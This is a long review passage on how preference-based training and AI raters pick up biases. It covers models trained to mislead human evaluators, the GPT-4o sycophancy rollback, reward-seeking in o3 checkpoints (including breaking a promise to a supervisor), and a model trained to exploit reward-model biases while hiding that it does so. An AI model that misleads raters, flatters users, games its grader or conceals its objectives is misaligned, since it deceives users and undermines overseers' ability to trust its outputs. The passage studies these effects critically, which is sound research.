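The raters preferred longer answers only mildly, and always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT choices. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. These two figures are not on the same scale, but the reward model's most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. This reward model had 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give padded answers lower scores instead.

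### Wrong answers that look right

Training could do more damage by making errors harder to spot than by making answers longer, which may only waste the reader's time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after training.

In the first task, Llama-2-7B answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in the APPS benchmark. For this task, the researchers hired 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

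The story task had two versions, one with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and one with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. No large collection of human verdicts existed for the programs, so Wen and colleagues simulated them. In a pilot, people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

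| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed. With the Arena reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the same as guessing. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

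The raters worked as hard as before, but the answers had changed. They used the full three minutes on the story task with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and then drifted to the other, while the trained model stuck to its choice and backed it with invented evidence that sounded relevant. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, which led the students to rely on a few tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

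Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

That reward may not have been ordinary. In a 2026 conference paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer had enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original settings, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

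They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process texts of that length, and had the policy reason before it answered. With the Arena reward, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% (an appendix gives 36% to 70%). When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

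Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it. When neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to determine the correct answer, training can improve only the policy's persuasiveness. The story results come from this situation, so they are weak evidence about training in which the reward model has access to the facts.

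The re-check also has gaps, because it covers only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgements. Nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. The flaw affects the programming result less, because the tests could detect at least some faulty programs. But the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. Only ten students judged the programs, and nobody has repeated that experiment without these faults.

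### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

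The two accounts don't quite match. The first describes thumbs data as an established way of shaping the models, while the second presents the reward based on that data as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data differently, but neither account says whether it had.

Adding a reward can undo a safeguard even if the safeguard itself is unchanged. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 1.0 higher on the thumbs reward. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If that weight drops to 60%, it scores 0.1 higher. For a starting model that flatters in 20% of its answers and an optimisation strength of 10, training with the first weighting lowers that share to about 3%, and training with the second raises it to about 40%.

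A thumbs-up is also a different kind of evidence from a comparison, because the rater has seen only one answer, with no franker alternative beside it. The rater is usually the person the answer flatters, whereas the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged replies to other people.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' concerns. User approval thus served both as a training signal and as a test of the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against using the same pool of raters for both.

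Withdrawing the update restored the earlier behaviour, so something in the update was responsible for the shift. OpenAI inferred that the thumbs data played a part, writing only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward contributed.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using creatures such as goblins and gremlins as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that these metaphors were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot.

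The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as any other response. The personality's instructions included using playful language and enjoying the world's strangeness, which explains some whimsy but not why it so often involved goblins.

During training, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and found that this reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. Because this figure is a share of datasets, we can't tell from it how often the words raised an individual answer's score, or by how much. The intended quality was a playful, nerdy style, and the creature words were a spurious feature.

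The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The mentions without the instructions started from a much lower level.

The habit could also spread through reused outputs. Developers often train a new model to imitate answers that an earlier one wrote, and many of the imitation examples for GPT-5.5 contained the words "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company has since dropped the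 reward, removed examples with creature words from the training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid such words in the coding tool Codex.

OpenAI examined the suspected reward directly and tracked the habit during training, so its case is stronger than the one it made for GPT-4o. However, it does not report an experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, rather than because they mentioned goblins. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula implies that a trait spreads in either case, because it only has to be more common among the answers with high rewards. The inference that reused outputs played a role is more tentative and rests on the words' presence in GPT-5.5's data.

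OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from people, a reward model fitted to their choices, or a language model following written criteria. So nobody outside the company can tell whether raters liked the goblins (a rating gap) or a reward model learned to favor them by accident (a learning gap).

### A model tuned for votes

Meta deliberately tuned a model for people's preferences, whereas in the GPT-4o and goblin cases a bias got in unnoticed. Its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick quoted a high Chatbot Arena score that belonged to an experimental chat version, not to the model that developers could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to optimise for human preference. It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said style and tone seemed to have mattered. A Meta spokesperson said the company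 experiments with all types of custom variants.

Meta described the experimental version as optimised for conversation, but did not disclose how it was tuned or whether the tuning used Arena votes. The version's fall in the ranking once Arena controlled for emoji and tone suggests that style had contributed to its position. Voters did prefer this version, so its score accurately measured their votes, but the score was a poor guide to the model that other people would be using.

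### Approval from the people being flattered

The GPT-4o episode involved one update to one product. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured flattery across 11 models and tested its effects on the people who receive it. They focused less on factual agreement than on whether a model endorses what a user has done. In one example, retold by Fortune (2026), a visitor had left litter in a park without bins and asked about it. A popular human reply on Reddit explained that the park has no bins because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home.

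The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, which is a larger gap than a 49% relative increase. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people endorsed the user in 39% of general requests for advice and the models in about 86%, a difference of 47 points. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least flattering model to 55 for the most flattering.

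A second comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Stanford University (2026), in its summary of the research, attributes the 49% to the advice questions and the Reddit posts together, and 49 is also the average of the preprint's 47 and 51. If the researchers calculated it that way, half of the headline figure depends on a baseline of zero that they chose in advance. That choice is reasonable for testing whether models excuse bad behaviour, but it makes the figure weak evidence of how often they flatter people in general.

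The rates also leave out noncommittal answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only responses that explicitly endorsed or declined to endorse the user's action. For a typical model, they counted 885 of the 3,027 responses to advice questions, or about 29%. The human answers came from highly rated Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's. Even so, a somewhat gentler baseline would not remove the gap, which was 38 points even for the least flattering model.

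The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure the effects on users. The preprint describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which the forum had blamed the person asking, followed by an AI response that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. They then answered as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who got flattering responses and people who did not.

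| Rating | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for participants' personality, attitudes to AI and other traits.

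Cheng and colleagues decided which kind of response people saw, so their experiments show that flattery caused the higher ratings. But they did not test how the 11 commercial and open models came to flatter. They measured finished models, without comparing them before and after preference-based training, so it is an inference that the models learned to flatter because users or raters approved of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the 2026 paper that compared the two kinds of training data, gives some reason to suspect that the example answers also contributed.

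### The approval loop

If a developer uses approval as a reward, the effects found in these experiments form a feedback loop. People rate flattering answers higher, training makes them more common, and the next batch of ratings comes from conversations with a more flattering model. The effect of even a slight preference can accumulate. Suppose the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers and users favour the flattering answer 56% of the time in every round. If each round of training starts from the previous round's model and has an optimisation strength of 1, flattery rises to 24% after one round, 40% after four and 74% after ten.

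The mix of users may change too. Suppose half of them choose flattery 70% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 60%. If those who like flattery come back twice as often, they supply two thirds of the ratings, and the average rises to 63%. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they did. They also point out that a developer whose users enjoy flattery has little commercial incentive to reduce it.

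The calculation assumes that nothing counteracts the drift. In practice, developers combine several rewards, often restart from an earlier model, and can test for sycophancy before a release. With GPT-4o, OpenAI stopped the loop within days, after complaints and its own monitoring made the change obvious. A drift of a few points per update would be much harder to notice. There is no public evidence that tracks one product through several rounds, so the loop remains a well-supported prediction. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated its first step directly.

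### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

In all of these cases, the policy could have learned a habit, such as longer answers or more mentions of goblins, simply because training made it more frequent. A more capable model might also infer what its grader scores highly and act on that. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model in training or an automatic judge in a test.

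In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in an OpenAI model, which they define as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. OpenAI collaborated on the research with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one of their examples, a model is asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

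An example like this is hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may distrust what it reads in a request, or act on a belief without mentioning it. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs themselves. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain feature and that some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

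grader gap = share of outputs with the feature when the grader likes it − share when the grader dislikes it

Suppose the feature is a compact way of writing a loop. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either party's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority's preferences would have a negative gap. Without the opposing authority, a model might write compact loops merely because its training data discussed them so much, or because it assumed that users liked them too.

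Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of the model saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then cannot finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

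To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its grader gap on the compact-loop test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model trained to cheat had learned to do so less thoroughly, and its gap changed far less.

When the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, its behaviour changed too, which shows that the behaviour depended on those beliefs. The conclusion that reinforcement learning strengthened this dependence comes from a trend within a single run. These versions of the model had not gone through the safety training that released models receive. The run was also not specifically an example of learning from raters' preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about rater bias.

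An ordinary policy has to discover a rater bias gradually, from the rewards its own answers receive, but a reward-seeking model that already believed raters like confident or flattering answers could give them from the start, even on subjects its training had never covered. It might also behave well only where it expected to be rewarded for it. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising such a model for misconduct may only teach it more about what the grader penalises.

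A model can learn to exploit a list of biases if researchers train it to. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it does so. It recreates a model that Anthropic researchers had used earlier in 2025, when four teams tried to identify that model's hidden objective. Because the cause of its behavior is known, the new model is useful for testing detection methods, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces similar behavior.

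## Do AI raters avoid the biases of human raters?

AI raters favour many of the traits that influence human raters, including length, formatting and agreement with the user. They do so even though they don't get tired or rushed and have nothing to gain from answers that flatter the user. In one direct comparison, they chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Their choices can also depend on the order of the answers and on which model wrote each one.

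### How AI ratings are made

An AI rater is a language model that is given a user's request, two answers and some criteria, such as an instruction to pick the more accurate answer. It outputs its choice, sometimes after reasoning at length. Researchers often call such a model a judge. Developers can train a reward model on its choices, use them for DPO, or turn each one directly into a reward for the policy. A bias in the choices is part of the rating gap in all three cases. The last method avoids the errors a separate reward model would add, but it trains the policy towards whatever the AI rater tends to choose.

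The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic used AI ratings to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote a list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a language model criticised and revised its own answers using the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and an AI rater chose between them according to a principle from the list. People still made the choices about helpfulness, and the researchers trained a reward model on both sets of choices.

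AI ratings are now common in public preference data, including the Skywork and UltraFeedback collections. It is harder to tell how much the leading companies rely on AI ratings because developers often do not disclose their training data, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Leakage*.

### Order, length and invented authority

Researchers test for order bias by showing an AI rater the same two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. A rater that judges only quality should pick the same answer both times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test of this kind, in which most of the AI raters favoured whichever answer came first. Reward models that score one answer at a time cannot have this bias.

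*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 raters for order bias and 11 other biases. Eleven of the raters were language models that write their verdicts, and seven were reward models. The researchers started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. To test for biases such as length, they had a language model rewrite both answers, adding the trait to the worse one and removing it from the better one. In the paper's example of false authority, the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 comes with a citation to volume 4 of the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy".

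The table shows how often a rater's correct choice became wrong after the change. For example, if a rater got 80 pairs right at first and then got 8 of those wrong, its rate would be 10%.

| Rater | Order | Length | Authority | Formatting | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
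| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 22.5% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | – | 15.5% | 3.6% | 20.4% | 13.7% |

Order bias can make a weak rater look accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 83.0% of the time when the better answer always came first, but more than half of those correct choices became wrong when the answers were swapped. The stronger models largely resisted this effect and the invented citations, but length and formatting misled them more easily.

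Cues outside the answers also changed AI raters' choices. When the prompt said that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices and 8.8% of o4-mini's became wrong. Another test put the phrase "wait, wait, wait" between a better answer and a worse one, as if the second were correcting the first. Between 7% and 34% of correct choices then became wrong, depending on the rater.

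These rates overstate how much accuracy the stronger raters lost, because those raters also changed some wrong choices to right ones. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 choices from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

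However, the researchers' filtering may have led them to underestimate any bias that the tested raters share with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept a rewritten pair only if that model still chose the answer that people had preferred. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but it would also have removed pairs in which the added trait misled the model.

Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning before the verdict for the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. However, Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had an overall rate of 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini's 12.3%, so general capability may explain the difference equally well. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to bias. Two of the reward models were about 83% accurate before the changes, but one then lost 11.4% of its correct choices and the other 23.3%. The newest raters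 in the test date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people and three AI raters (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same counterfactual pairs. The AI raters chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so chance could move it by up to ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference.

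The AI raters in this comparison favoured flattery more than the human raters did, but the humans were judging replies to other people's opinions. The gap might be smaller if the human raters were the users being flattered.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 8.1% of its correct choices to sycophancy in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, where one answer in each pair was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs had nearly the same content, so a small bias could decide the choice. Suppose a rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it picks the flattering answer 80% of the time when the content is equal. Flattery then adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to an answer's score. If the frank answer is otherwise better by 3 points, the flattering one still scores 1.61 lower, and the rater picks it only 17% of the time. The same bias therefore matters most when the answers are otherwise similar, which is also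 when preference data is hardest to check.

### Preference for the rater's own text

An AI rater may also favour its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a model may give its own answers high scores because they are better, and later research has tried to separate this explanation from bias.

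Questions with known answers can help separate a model's bias towards its own answers from a justified preference for correct ones. Using such questions, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified because their answers were right. Models still showed a harmful preference for their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they handled badly. Having the model reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

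Summaries and essays have no answer key, so researchers use other models as a reference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) counts self-preference as illegitimate only when a model picks its own summary and raters from other model families prefer the other summary. It runs each comparison in both orders and discards any where the order changes the result. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score from the score a model gives its own answer, and reports some self-preference even in reasoning models. Both methods depend on sound reference judgements.

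A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge other answers to it, so it might pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers in the same situation. If the model chose its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's wrong answers 50% of the time, self-preference could explain only the extra ten percentage points. After this correction, 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant, but those examples contained 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

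In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose a set of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. All ten then rated every set from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The elements were ready-made sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. The sets still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

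The AI raters favoured their own selections by an average of only 0.003 points once Chae and colleagues had adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each rater. This average leaves out two raters that gave almost everything similar scores. Before the adjustment, some models seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly all the other raters also placed its selections among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower.

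An average close to zero can hide opposite leanings, and a further analysis found that the ten raters differed considerably. A model may also favour its own prose because the wording is predictable to it, and the experiment's design excludes this suspected cause of self-preference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models have no general preference for their own choices, but it doesn't rule out a preference for their own style.

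Chae and colleagues then told the raters who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the rater's own scored an average of 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Those labelled as another model's work scored 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false, so the real author made almost no difference to the effect of the label. Developers can avoid this effect by hiding the author's identity, but traces of the author's style remain. Those traces could also matter when an employer's AI screener reads job applications written with the same model.

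### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues found that AI raters also favour models trained on text the raters generated, a bias they call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a smaller model to imitate each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then rated the copies' answers to new questions.

The researchers measured leakage between two teachers by comparing the win rate each student received from its own teacher with the average of the rates it received from both. If a student won 62% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 38% according to the other, the average would be 50%, and its own teacher's rate would be 12 points, or 24%, above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

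The table gives scores for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and raters.

| Relation between the AI rater and the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the rater's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

All these students learned by imitating their teachers' answers. When students instead learned through DPO from the teachers' choices between two answers, the score was only 5.2%. In this experiment, preference data passed on much less of a teacher's style than example answers did. However, many developers use both kinds of data, so an AI rater may judge a model that has already learned to write like the rater.

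The raters could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they probably did not favour them deliberately. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did have a recognisable style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

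Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. The score measures only how far two raters differ, so this could mean that neither favoured its own student, or that both overrated both students because they favoured the same style.

### Training against a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens to a model trained to win an AI model's approval. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two versions of a text. The researchers trained the writing models on the version that most characters chose and, in the runs shown below, also on the characters' reasons.

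GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims. In sales pitches, it looked for misrepresentations of the product. In the other two tasks, it looked for any figure not in the source material, although such a figure could still be true. A win rate of 50% would mean the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Texts flagged before → after |
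|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The models gained simulated sales, votes and likes in every row, and false claims increased in five of the six, mostly by small amounts. The abstract's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from a different training method. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49.

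When El and Zou described the audience with facts such as age and income instead of a biography, misrepresentation in sales again rose on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. These choices came from 38 people and only 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. It still suggests that a style learned from an AI audience can also appeal to people. El and Zou did not test whether the false claims caused the appeal.

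The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, not the original product information. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product information did not mention. The customers could not tell that this detail was invented, so it would have seemed informative. The experiment therefore does not separate the AI raters' preferences from the effects of missing information, and people shown only the pitches might have rewarded the same inventions. El and Zou suggest repeating the training with real users, who could draw on outside knowledge.

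### What AI raters do better

AI raters also have advantages. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people $1 for each comparison. At that price, the 9,000 unlabelled evaluations in Chae and colleagues' first experiment would have cost $9,000. Few human raters would have judged 300 selections three times each. A developer can also keep the same version of an AI rater for a whole project, whereas the people in a human workforce change.

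Biases are also easier to measure in AI raters. A language model can judge two answers again with no memory of its first choice, so researchers can change one detail and attribute any consistent change in the verdict to it. A person may remember the first choice, so comparable tests on people would need a new group for each version of an answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated the tests on language models for 12 biases, and *BiasScope* (2026) also automates the search for biases.

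Outsiders can inspect the written criteria given to an AI rater if the developer publishes them, but the rater may not follow them. On pairs that people had judged, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 erred in favour of its student models 17.8 percentage points more often than against them. The difference was 18.3 points with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, and fell only to 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step.

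On ordinary pairs of responses, good AI raters agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In 500 pairs that no AI model had filtered, Zhou and colleagues' three most accurate AI raters matched the human choice 73 to 74% of the time, which is similar to how often InstructGPT's human raters agreed with one another. For the professional work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

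Agreement is higher still when researchers average over many questions. Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI rater, ranks models in almost the same order as human votes on Chatbot Arena's hard prompts, with a rank correlation of 96.7%. But AI and human rankings can also agree because both kinds of rater favor long, well-formatted answers.

### Errors that do not average out

Taking a majority vote among several AI raters reduces independent random errors but strengthens biases that the raters share. If three raters each err independently 20% of the time, the majority errs only about 10% of the time. But if each independently picks the flattering answer in 80% of equally good pairs, the majority picks it about 90% of the time.

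Some biases appear across models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' three AI raters came from different companies, and all of them favoured flattery. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that most of the models it tested leaned towards accepting answers as correct. It assumes that a rater either gives the right verdict or falls back on a habitual one. It estimated that Llama 2 70B gives the right verdict 66% of the time and says "correct" in 99% of the remaining cases. Such a rater would accept about 34% of wrong answers but reject only 0.3% of right ones. Adding more raters with the same habit would not correct the bias.

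A rater from a different company does not guarantee independence either. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that a bias may persist because models train on overlapping text. None of these results shows how often different AI raters make the same mistake on the same pair, which a developer would need to know to choose a good panel.

Shared biases also make remedies harder to test. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 as an independent evaluator to check whether correcting a reward model had made policies less wordy and sycophantic. But if Claude Sonnet 5 shares the reward model's bias toward flattery, it could miss some of the flattery that remained.

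## Are stereotypes about groups of people learned too?

Preference-based training can also lead a model to treat groups of people differently. A reward model may give lower scores to a group's way of writing, regardless of content. It may give higher scores to answers that repeat a stereotype, such as the idea that nurses are women. Its scores for opinions may also match some groups' views better than others'. Researchers have found signs of all three, but they have rarely established whether the bias came from raters' prejudices, the choice of raters or the underlying language model. Most tested only reward models and did not train a policy to see whether it would pick up the bias.

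### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and on White Mainstream English, often called Standard American English. They took 1,843 entries from the benchmark RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Almost all the text was in White Mainstream English. They used software to rewrite it in African American Language, applying ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

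All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the PIN example, one reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in White Mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the question was in African American Language.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 reward models favoured the White Mainstream English version, but the rewriting may be partly responsible. Linguistics students who speak African American Language rated social media posts altered by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model might give unnatural text a lower score even if it is not biased against the dialect.

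The researchers therefore added 2,365 pairs in which people had produced the African American Language text, mostly on Twitter, and other people had translated it. The table shows how many reward models significantly favoured each dialect.

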